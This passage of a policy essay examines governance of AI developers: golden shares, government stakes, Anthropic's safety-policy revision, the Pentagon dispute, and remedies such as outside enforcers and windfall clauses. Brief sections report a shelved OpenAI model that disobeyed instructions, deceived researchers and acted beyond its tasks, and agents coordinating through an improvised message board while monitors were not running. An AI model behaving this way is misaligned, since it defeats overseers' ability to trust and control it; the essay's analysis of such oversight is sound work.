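The government can also appoint and remove one director. The share pays no dividends, carries no other voting rights and cannot be transferred. Its terms are in U.S. Steel's charter, but the companies did not release the full security agreement, according to Fortune.

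The powers belong to Trump, or someone he chooses, while he is president. Under any other president they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, PublicSource reports from the companies' filings. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump gave the veto powers to William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, and appointed as a director David Shapiro, a lawyer there. Both keep their roles only while they work for the government, and Trump can replace them sooner.

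The administration had already used the share as a threat. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there in November but keep paying them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned the chief executive that the government would not allow the stoppage (AIST, *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown*, 2025). The company reversed its decision on September 19. The White House later said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (TTNews, 2025).

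The government changed a major business decision within weeks, without suing or casting a formal veto. No stockholder in a public benefit corporation could act that fast. But the share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants within the United States, a move its union had feared. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said in *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (Portside, 2026, republished from Bloomberg Law) that the share would give workers significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president but was otherwise "a wild card".

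### Intel's different bargain

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is an investment, not a golden share. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion in promised but unpaid grants into about 10% of the company, at $20.47 a share. Intel said the government would have no board seat and would vote with Intel's directors on most matters. The government can buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories within five years, which discourages Intel from doing so but does not forbid it.

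The government has little say in how Intel is run but can make a lot of money from its stake. The original stake was worth about $52 billion at $120 a share, the price that the blog post *Wind of Change* gave in 2026. At U.S. Steel, the government has a say in how the company is run but gets no dividends.

The Trump administration has taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, including Intel, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* criticises these deals as ad hoc and opaque, because the executive branch makes them one at a time. Norway and Singapore, by contrast, have investment funds that their legislatures authorised. FPRI's *America Incorporated* (2025) is more sympathetic to government investment but also recommends a dedicated fund with professional oversight.

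### China's 1% stakes

China uses very small holdings, which it calls special management shares, to gain influence over internet companies. According to the NZ Herald, its media regulator advised state groups taking such shares in 2016 to ask for at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content. The state usually buys into a subsidiary that holds important licences, so it does not need a large stake in the parent.

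Three state entities jointly own 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, through a holding company. NDTV reports that the stake came with a board seat at the subsidiary, which holds some of the licences for ByteDance's main Chinese apps. A similar investor bought 1% of a unit of Weibo, a social media platform, in 2020. In January 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba unit, which then appointed a director with the same name as one of the regulator's officials. People familiar with that deal told reporters that it was meant to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser.

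Angela Zhang, a law professor, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the investments in ByteDance and Weibo's parent, Sina, had let the Chinese government appoint directors, veto important decisions and influence content more directly. There is little public evidence that these directors changed particular decisions. Their effect is also hard to isolate because regulators could already order the companies to remove content.

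The Oman Observer commentary *China's golden tech grab* suggests that the stakes can also benefit the companies by sparing them trouble with regulators. It reports that the state's internet fund has invested in more than 40 technology companies, including the AI developer SenseTime, but that most of these investments do not seem to be golden shares.

### Proposals for stakes in American AI developers

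In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund, to which AI companies would donate shares and from which Americans would receive the returns. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill that would claim 50% of every "systemically important" AI company, from model developers to chipmakers (Wu 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). The government would get full voting rights and board seats, according to *Wind of Change*, by the blogger betterthanrandom.

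Within days Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Sam Altman's idea was for all the leading AI companies to do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out". Anthropic later announced its own Public Benefit Fund, also starting at 5%, but kept control of it. By early December, the government appears not to have reached an agreement with any of the three companies.

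A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth roughly $38 billion in September 2026, or a little over $100 for each American. A stake of that size would give the government almost no control. Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors, and 5% of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares would carry about 2.5% of the general vote. Even half of OpenAI's common stock would not give the government a board seat unless Sanders' bill overrode the Foundation's rights. If OpenAI issued new shares to give the government half, the Foundation's 26% stake would shrink to 13%.

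A compulsory transfer might face a constitutional challenge because the government must pay for private property it takes. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, Avi-Yonah (2026) discusses a plan for companies to issue free shares to the public. He argues that creating such a stake through an act of Congress would make it more transparent and accountable than deals struck by the president.

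Some senators dislike government stakes altogether. In *Debatable*, a news feature, Mike Rounds worries that the government would be tied to one company when another had a better product. Josh Hawley opposes "big government owning Big Tech" but is open to a sovereign wealth fund.

### Would the government have a reason to be careful?

Owning shares in AI developers could make the government less willing to regulate them, a conflict raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). A strict safety rule that cut a company's value would also cut the value of the public's shares. The security writer Bruce Schneier makes a similar argument about Norway in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). He writes that the Norwegian wealth fund's large oil holdings have not made oil companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on those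 companies has held back its climate policy.

The Norwegian comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Norway also depends heavily on taxing oil production. Taxes give a government an interest in an industry's profits even if it owns no shares. The American corporate tax rate is 21%, so a profitable AI developer would already owe the government far more of its income than a 5% stockholder could claim. A 50% stake would give the government a much stronger incentive to protect the developer's profits. A golden share without dividends would avoid this particular conflict.

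A donated stake might also earn the donor goodwill. CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions Altman's stated aim of sharing AI's gains, and also the possibility that he wanted to befriend Trump or win government contracts. He could have had all of these motives, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* objects more broadly that government ownership of important technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". That is too strong, since Taiwan's government supplied almost half of the original capital of TSMC, which became the world's leading contract chipmaker. Cronyism is the more serious worry for AI, because an official who can veto a company's plans can also ask for favours.

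### Who would use a veto for safety?

A government could be a better enforcer than a charity or a trust. It can hire technical experts, use intelligence about foreign hackers and pay for a long court case. Voters can replace the people in charge, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials block the release of a dangerous model, but only if its terms covered releases as well as the usual matters of takeovers and headquarters.

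A golden share gives its holder powers but no duty to use them. By contrast, OpenAI's directors must put the mission first in safety decisions, and an attorney general can go to court if they do not. It would be hard to make a president veto a reckless release that promised jobs or an advantage over China. The Trump administration has used its golden share in U.S. Steel to appoint a director and, by threatening a veto, to keep a plant running. China's government uses its stakes mainly to control content.

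Officials could even use a safety veto to make a developer less careful. They might refuse to approve a share sale until the company dropped its limits on military uses of AI, the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Narrow terms would reduce this risk, because officials would have less to bargain with if the veto covered only the release of models with specified dangerous abilities, and not investment or fundraising.

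### One company or the whole industry

A veto over one developer does little if its rivals can release equally dangerous models. Suppose two companies have each built a model that can help criminals attack power grids, and the government holds a golden share in only one. The government can stop that company's release, but criminals can use the other model, and the blocked company loses customers. A licensing law could hold both companies to the same standard. China uses both licensing and state shareholdings to regulate AI. Since 2023 it has required developers of chatbots for the general public to pass a security assessment, whether or not the state owns shares in them.

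Volkswagen shows the difference between owning a stake in a company and regulating it. The German state of Lower Saxony has about 20% of the carmaker's votes, enough to block major decisions, and two seats on its supervisory board. Volkswagen still sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators, who had no shares or board seats, forced it to admit the cheating in 2015. Unlike them, Lower Saxony also had an interest in protecting the company's jobs.

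A licensing law normally sets out what a company must prove and lets it appeal to a court, much the same features that saved Belgium's golden shares. But such a law takes time to pass, and a technical standard may soon be out of date. A government can negotiate a golden share sooner if the company needs something from it, as Nippon needed approval to buy U.S. Steel. OpenAI and Anthropic do not need that kind of approval to stay in business, so they would have to agree to a golden share or Congress would have to impose one.

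A golden share would be more useful for protecting a developer's other safeguards. California, for example, would have to go to court to stop the OpenAI Foundation from giving up control of the company. A veto over that one decision would let the state block it without a lawsuit and without giving officials the power to run the business. The public would still depend on the official who held the share, since an attorney general who favoured the change could consent to it.

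## Do these structures hold when investors, staff and rivals push the other way?

Mission-driven developers have resisted some kinds of pressure and yielded to others. Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, though its executives said refusing could cost billions of dollars. But it dropped a promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman in 2023, then took him back when the staff threatened to leave.

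### Amoral drift

In their 2017 reply to Friedman, Hart and Zingales predicted that publicly traded companies would shed their social commitments over time, which they called "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, attributes the drift to stockholders, who care about a company's harmful conduct only as far as they feel responsible for it, and feel hardly responsible when they hold a tiny fraction of the votes.

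Suppose a stockholder would pay $50,000 to stop a company from abandoning its safety work. A buyer who plans to abandon it offers her $10,000 more than her shares are worth. If her decision has a one in a million chance of determining whether the takeover succeeds, refusing costs her $10,000 for an expected benefit she values at five cents. She sells, and so do thousands of others who would have preferred the company to keep its safety work. Directors who foresee this may cut the safety work themselves to raise profits before a buyer appears.

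Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could resist the drift with protective charter clauses, unequal voting rights or boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions of all three. The Harvard chapter argues that these remedies guard against stockholders, but that "superstakeholders" are a greater threat to an AI developer's mission. These are employees and suppliers who own a stake in the company and also provide something it cannot do without.

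Employees with valuable shares gain more from a risky success than those paid only a salary, who have good reason to want a stable employer. Employees with shares can also cripple the company by leaving, which an outside investor cannot do. A supplier of computing power has similar leverage. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

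The chapter is more convincing about these groups' power than about their motives. Employees may follow a chief executive out of loyalty, and they can press for caution as well as profit.

### Can better rules prevent the drift?

Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who wrote with Bebchuk about stakeholder governance, doubts that even perfect rules would hold. According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, an online law journal, Tallarita pointed out in a December 2023 article that a rival can hire a company's researchers and put them to work without its restrictions, as Microsoft later did with Inflection's. Investors can also move their money, and they will prefer a developer that leaves the question of profit open over one that binds itself completely to forgo it.

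Tallarita still thinks governance is worth improving. Board Agenda (2023) quotes his advice that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives". But he expects governments to need "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear proliferation.

Gatti agrees that directors' incentives favour investors, and concludes that companies should write specific obligations instead of relying on directors' discretion. He also asks who would represent the public while the company's own lawyers drafted those obligations. At OpenAI, two attorneys general eventually represented the public and obtained the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

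The enormous sums that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised do not refute Tallarita's point about capital. Neither company has ruled out large profits, so investors have not had to choose between a fully constrained developer and a less constrained one.

Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue instead that people who can override investors without answering to them may overreach. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors' attempt to end sales in the occupied territories led Unilever to make those sales permanent. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board also hurt investors and its own mission when it dismissed Altman.

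A May 2026 paper favors Anthropic's trust because a supermajority of investors could abolish it, but Anthropic's new share structure has since put that power in doubt. Two cases are also weak evidence for a general rule, and trustees who fear dismissal by investors are more likely to do too little.

### The race argument

A developer with loyal staff and patient investors may still decide that caution is pointless if its rivals do not join in. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research.

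Suppose a careful developer's models add 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, while its research and example reduce it by 2. A pause that ended all the developer's influence would lower the risk by 1 point. But if its research and example reduced the risk by 4 points, the same pause would raise the risk by 1 point.

Nobody can measure either number, and a developer profits from estimates that favour continuing. Every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, which can keep all of them racing. The argument also leaves out how governments might react. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that a pause would be a credible warning and might prompt action on the whole industry.

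### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote.

About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, according to Fried and Reiter. Microsoft promised them all jobs and took a central role in the negotiations over Altman's return. Employees also had money at stake, because outside investors were backing out of plans to buy their shares and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

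Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. They gave in because they would otherwise have had almost no staff, though no judge or investor had overruled them. This supports Tallarita's point about talent. The Harvard chapter expresses doubt that a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have fared any better.

The episode is weaker evidence about how a dispute over safety would unfold. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. Fried and Reiter believe safety was part of the reason, and one former director said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. The board also gave staff very little explanation for dismissing a popular chief executive. Directors who could point to a specific dangerous model might keep more of their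 employees' support.

### Anthropic loosens its safety policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy described the protections that models would need as they became more capable, and implied that the company would stop training or releasing them if it could not keep the risks acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a new version that loosened several commitments:

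- It dropped the implied promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.
- Security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry, not something Anthropic promised to achieve alone.
- Anthropic had promised to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. The new policy has a much higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and turns the written safety argument into a recommendation.
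- It specifies protections only for the next level of capability, where the old version had looked two levels ahead.

The company kept its protections, including those meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It also added a public list of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, though this promise lapses if it loses that lead. It also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched. In both situations, it would lose relatively little ground by delaying. It has made no such promise for a close race against careless rivals, where competitive pressure would be greatest. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate.

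The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund therefore came to see the revision as more honest than a commitment the company would probably not have kept. They still think the revision makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

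Anthropic's stated reason for giving up its unilateral commitment was competition from rivals rather than pressure from investors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the dangerous situation it describes, in which one developer pauses and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the commitment before that situation had tested it.

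Anthropic's board approved the change unanimously, according to the TIME report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, so the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) voted for it too. The trust had no veto, because the policy only requires the board to consult it about changes. Nobody has published what the trustees advised.

The trust has since gained some power under the policy. In April the trustees received the right to regular briefings, to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to a change log from Anthropic (2026). Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether to go ahead with a model, then inform the board and the trust. But if they rely heavily on the argument that other developers'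 models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

That gives the trustees a veto where the race argument is most tempting, but the board would only have to consult them before removing it from the policy.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

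Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic published its looser safety policy, and gave the company three days to accept his terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered it removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

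The label put far more than the original contract at risk, because it also restricted what defence contractors could use for Pentagon work. Anthropic's executives said it could cost the company billions of dollars in lost business and reputational damage, according to CGTN (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic mainly for criticising its views, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, finding that the department had ample grounds to see a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

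Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the business, which is the clearest public case of a mission-driven developer accepting a large cost to keep a commitment. The company's legal form is harder to credit, because there is no public evidence that the trust intervened, and the business judgment rule would probably have protected an ordinary company's board that refused for reputational reasons. PBC status at least made the decision easier to defend against a stockholder who objected to the lost revenue.

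OpenAI and xAI faced the same demand and accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. OpenAI made its deal within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, though its leaders may not have wanted the military to use its models for either purpose. A company controlled by a charity and one controlled by Musk made the same choice, while Anthropic, another PBC, refused.

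### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

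OpenAI gave up a valuable product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But OpenAI could bear the loss because it had launched three other new models that month. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

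OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Safety and Security Committee, which had twice requested delays to earlier models, played any part this time. Stokel-Walker points out that under the company's framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Altman or his delegate may therefore have cancelled it without any prompting from the charity.

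An ordinary company would also have had good reason to hold this model back, since customers do not want software that deceives them. A harder test of the company's structure would be a model that served customers well but endangered everyone else.

### Doubts among the staff

That test may come soon. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

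These employees complicate the superstakeholder theory because they argued for caution, even though many of them own shares that could lose value if the companies held back their best models. So employees' power to leave, which defeated the board that dismissed Altman, could also strengthen a board that wanted to delay a release.

Anthropic's structure has to hold against heavy financial pressure. Fortune reported that the company's November filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience.

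Commitments on this scale can influence even trustees who own no shares, because a developer that cannot pay its suppliers cannot do safety research. People who care only about the mission therefore still have a reason to want the next model to sell. Class T and Class F shares can stop investors from replacing the directors, but the developer still has to pay for its data centres.

### Does legal form explain conduct?

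The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes a safety index in which independent experts grade the main developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu received a D, and Alibaba a D−.

The two developers with a binding public purpose took the top two of eight places. If legal form had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be one in 28. Among only the five American-owned developers, it would be one in ten.

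But Google DeepMind and Meta, both parts of ordinary corporations, were three steps apart on the grading scale, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were one step apart. Something other than legal form must explain most of the three-step gap. The index also relies heavily on what companies publish, which favours those that write detailed policies. OpenAI's grade came only weeks after the recapitalization, so it mostly reflects the company's conduct under its old structure.

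Founders' beliefs are the most obvious alternative to legal form as an explanation for a developer's conduct. People who worry about AI's dangers are more likely both to choose an unusual legal form and to test their models carefully. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how Anthropic would have behaved as an ordinary corporation with the same founders, and no such company exists. Comparing OpenAI before and after October 2025 does not help much, because its models, rivals and finances changed at the same time.

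The developers also influence one another. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023, and these frameworks became a basis for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. If a mission-driven developer leads its rivals to behave better, comparing it with them will understate its effect. But rivals may also treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

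The Pentagon dispute is in some ways a better comparison than the index, because several companies faced one demand at about the same time. It fits Gadinis's conclusion in a 2026 lecture on AI and company law: "Form widens the freedom to choose. It never guarantees the choice". Anthropic and OpenAI both had that freedom and used it differently.

### Calls for rules that bind everyone

Leaders of mission-driven developers now ask governments for constraints that their own corporate structures cannot provide. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. In November 2026 Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Altman had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, as had Musk and Demis Hassabis,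 who both work at companies with conventional structures.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Established companies could gain if compliance were too expensive for newcomers. But a developer that sincerely believes the race argument would probably also ask for such rules, because a rule for everyone would let it slow down without falling behind.

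Williams and Freund think Anthropic must, by its own logic, campaign harder for such rules. They add that it could make more promises without waiting for legislation. For example, it could promise minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. These promises would put it at little disadvantage in a race, so its rivals' behaviour is a poor reason not to make them.

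## What other governance designs have been proposed?

Lawyers, researchers and legislators have proposed remedies for most of the weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures. A developer could adopt many of these remedies on its own, but it could often drop them later, and they would not bind its rivals.

| Proposal | Weakness it addresses | Could one developer adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
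| Outside enforcer | Weak enforcement | Yes, by contract or trust agreement; a public right to sue needs a statute |
| Public reports on the mission | Weak enforcement | Yes |
| Separate boards, with staff and lawyers for the overseer | Captured or ill-informed boards | Yes |
| Internal audit | Captured or ill-informed boards | Yes |
| Windfall clause | Misdirected gains | Yes, but signing alone could put off investors |
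| Stop-and-assist pledge | Pressure to race | It can make the promise, but needs a suitable rival to carry it out |
| Joint or international ownership | Pressure to race | No; governments would have to agree |
| Evaluators inside the company | Weak enforcement and ill-informed boards | Yes, but it could also send them away |

### An enforcer with the right to sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, but trust law offers a way to give others a similar power. Under a type of trust that the Cayman Islands introduced in 1997, only a named enforcer can sue the trustees for neglecting the trust's purpose. Delaware's purpose trusts can also name enforcers, so Anthropic could seek to amend its trust agreement to give a university or consumer group that role. OpenAI could sign a contract that lets an outside organisation sue if directors consider profit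 when making a safety decision.

The hardest part is choosing the enforcer. A company would be tempted to pick a friendly one, while a hostile enforcer might sue for publicity or to help a rival. A legislature could instead give attorneys general the same power over PBCs that they have over charities. Delaware has little reason to do that because companies could incorporate elsewhere, so Congress would probably have to act.

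An enforcer also needs evidence. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require written records, made at the time, of how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reached its important decisions. Directors would then find it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

### Promises the public can check

Under California's SB 53, a statute on advanced AI, a developer can face penalties for breaking its own published safety framework. That makes a voluntary policy enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the company's Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of ability in areas such as hacking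 or biological research. Legislators can prevent companies from weakening their commitments in this way only by setting minimum requirements.

Reports on a company's mission have a similar weakness, because the company chooses what to measure. In its first Public Benefit Report, Anthropic assessed itself against five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". Many of her examples are beneficial uses of Claude, such as designing proteins and speeding up reports on an Ebola outbreak. These are evidence that the product is useful, but not that the company is cautious when caution is expensive.

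Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for more revealing information, such as yearly figures for the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC's) resources and whether the committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. OpenAI could easily publish the figures, but some safety findings are harder to publish because they could help attackers.

### Overseers who do not depend on the company

The simplest remedy for OpenAI's overlapping boards is to have no shared members. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over appointments would mostly protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. It cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered such powers that February as a defence against a takeover by Elon Musk.

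A completely separate board would know less about the company. OpenAI already partly addresses this problem by letting Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano attend the company's board meetings without being directors. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board but still left a seat empty for months, so independence does not guarantee that overseers will act.

Part-time overseers also need people to investigate for them. Not For Private Gain recommends full-time staff and outside experts for the SSC, and a chief executive other than Altman for the Foundation. Fifty specialists at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 0.025% of a stake worth $200 billion. The objection is that the specialists would still rely on the company's engineers for information and might hope to work for it later. But they could ask questions that directors with other jobs don't have time to ask.

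The overseer should have its own lawyers too, because a lawyer who advises both boards would struggle to help one challenge the other. This is an ordinary precaution, and MPower's independent directors took it when they reviewed the company's rescue deal.

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2023 that developers set up internal audit teams. These teams check whether a company's controls work and report directly to the board, not to the managers they are checking. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have internal auditors, though much of their work concerns finance.

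An internal audit team might have caught the problems that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI staff noticed agents using an improvised message board in May but did not understand its significance, and the company later acknowledged that its monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An auditor could have checked whether the monitors were running and told the directors. Schuett warned, however, that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and that the auditors may lack the skill to spot a bad practice.

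### Duties for directors

Directors of Delaware corporations must already make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's most important legal risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for receiving reports about food safety. An AI developer's directors might face a similar claim if they had no way of learning that a model had escaped its test environment. But judges have applied this duty mainly to compliance with legislation, so the duty would be more useful if legislators first set safety rules for AI.

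Gatti's proposal to give directors specific obligations would go further. It suits public safety better than the investor override that Fried and Reiter favour, because investors may profit from the risks that directors are supposed to prevent. A company can put such obligations in its charter, but imposing them on an unwilling company would require a statute.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a developer's promise, made in advance, to give away a rising share of any extreme profits. The idea comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expanded into a full report. The payments depend on the company's profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

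Suppose a developer earns $5 trillion in a year when gross world product is $268 trillion:

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

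The developer would give away just under 10% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning this much by 2060 and estimated the expected cost of its promise at about $650 million in present value. At the 10% discount rate they mention, the figure is closer to $1 billion, though both sums are small compared with the possible payments.

*The Windfall Clause* argued that American company law would allow a developer to promise to donate part of any enormous future profits, because judges should look at the promise's expected cost when it is signed. It compared the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later earned him more than $5.3 billion. This argument favours signing early. A developer already worth more than a trillion dollars is more likely to make enormous profits, so the promise would have a higher expected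 cost, and stockholders in an ordinary company would have a stronger case against it.

Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better, but point out that a clause needs only one company's agreement and can send money across borders. They also worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying.

The most serious objection is that investors might prefer a rival that has made no such promise. In the example, the clause takes less than a tenth of profits, so it should not deter many investors, though it would matter more to those betting on profits large enough to reach the 50% bracket.

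A windfall clause might also make developers less eager to race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which the prize is smaller if every company has signed. In the model, companies are more willing to sign when the race is dangerous and less willing when they dislike the causes that would receive the money. Real developers may also race for prestige or national advantage, and a clause does not reduce those incentives.

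No major developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's profit caps came closest to testing the idea, but the company removed them before they produced any money for the charity. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund can also grow with the company's value, but its directors decide whether it does.

### Agreements to stop racing

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that nears AGI first and to help it instead. The promise would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It was meant to avoid a late race that left no time for safety precautions. According to Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got" in the recapitalization.

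OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise, and its leaders would decide whether a rival qualified. They could almost always judge a rival too careless or too far from AGI. Stopping could also cost stockholders most of the profits they hoped for. The directors would have to ignore that loss if stopping counted as a safety decision, but OpenAI has not said whether it would. Competition authorities might also object to two leading developers joining forces.

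The promise would be more workable if an independent panel decided when the condition had been met and OpenAI specified in advance what help it would give. OpenAI could make both changes on its own.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. Its member states would jointly own and fund one secure laboratory, and would remove its competitors by banning the most advanced development everywhere else. The main danger is concentrated power, since whoever controlled the laboratory would have no rival to restrain them. The ban would fail if a major country refused to join or cheated.

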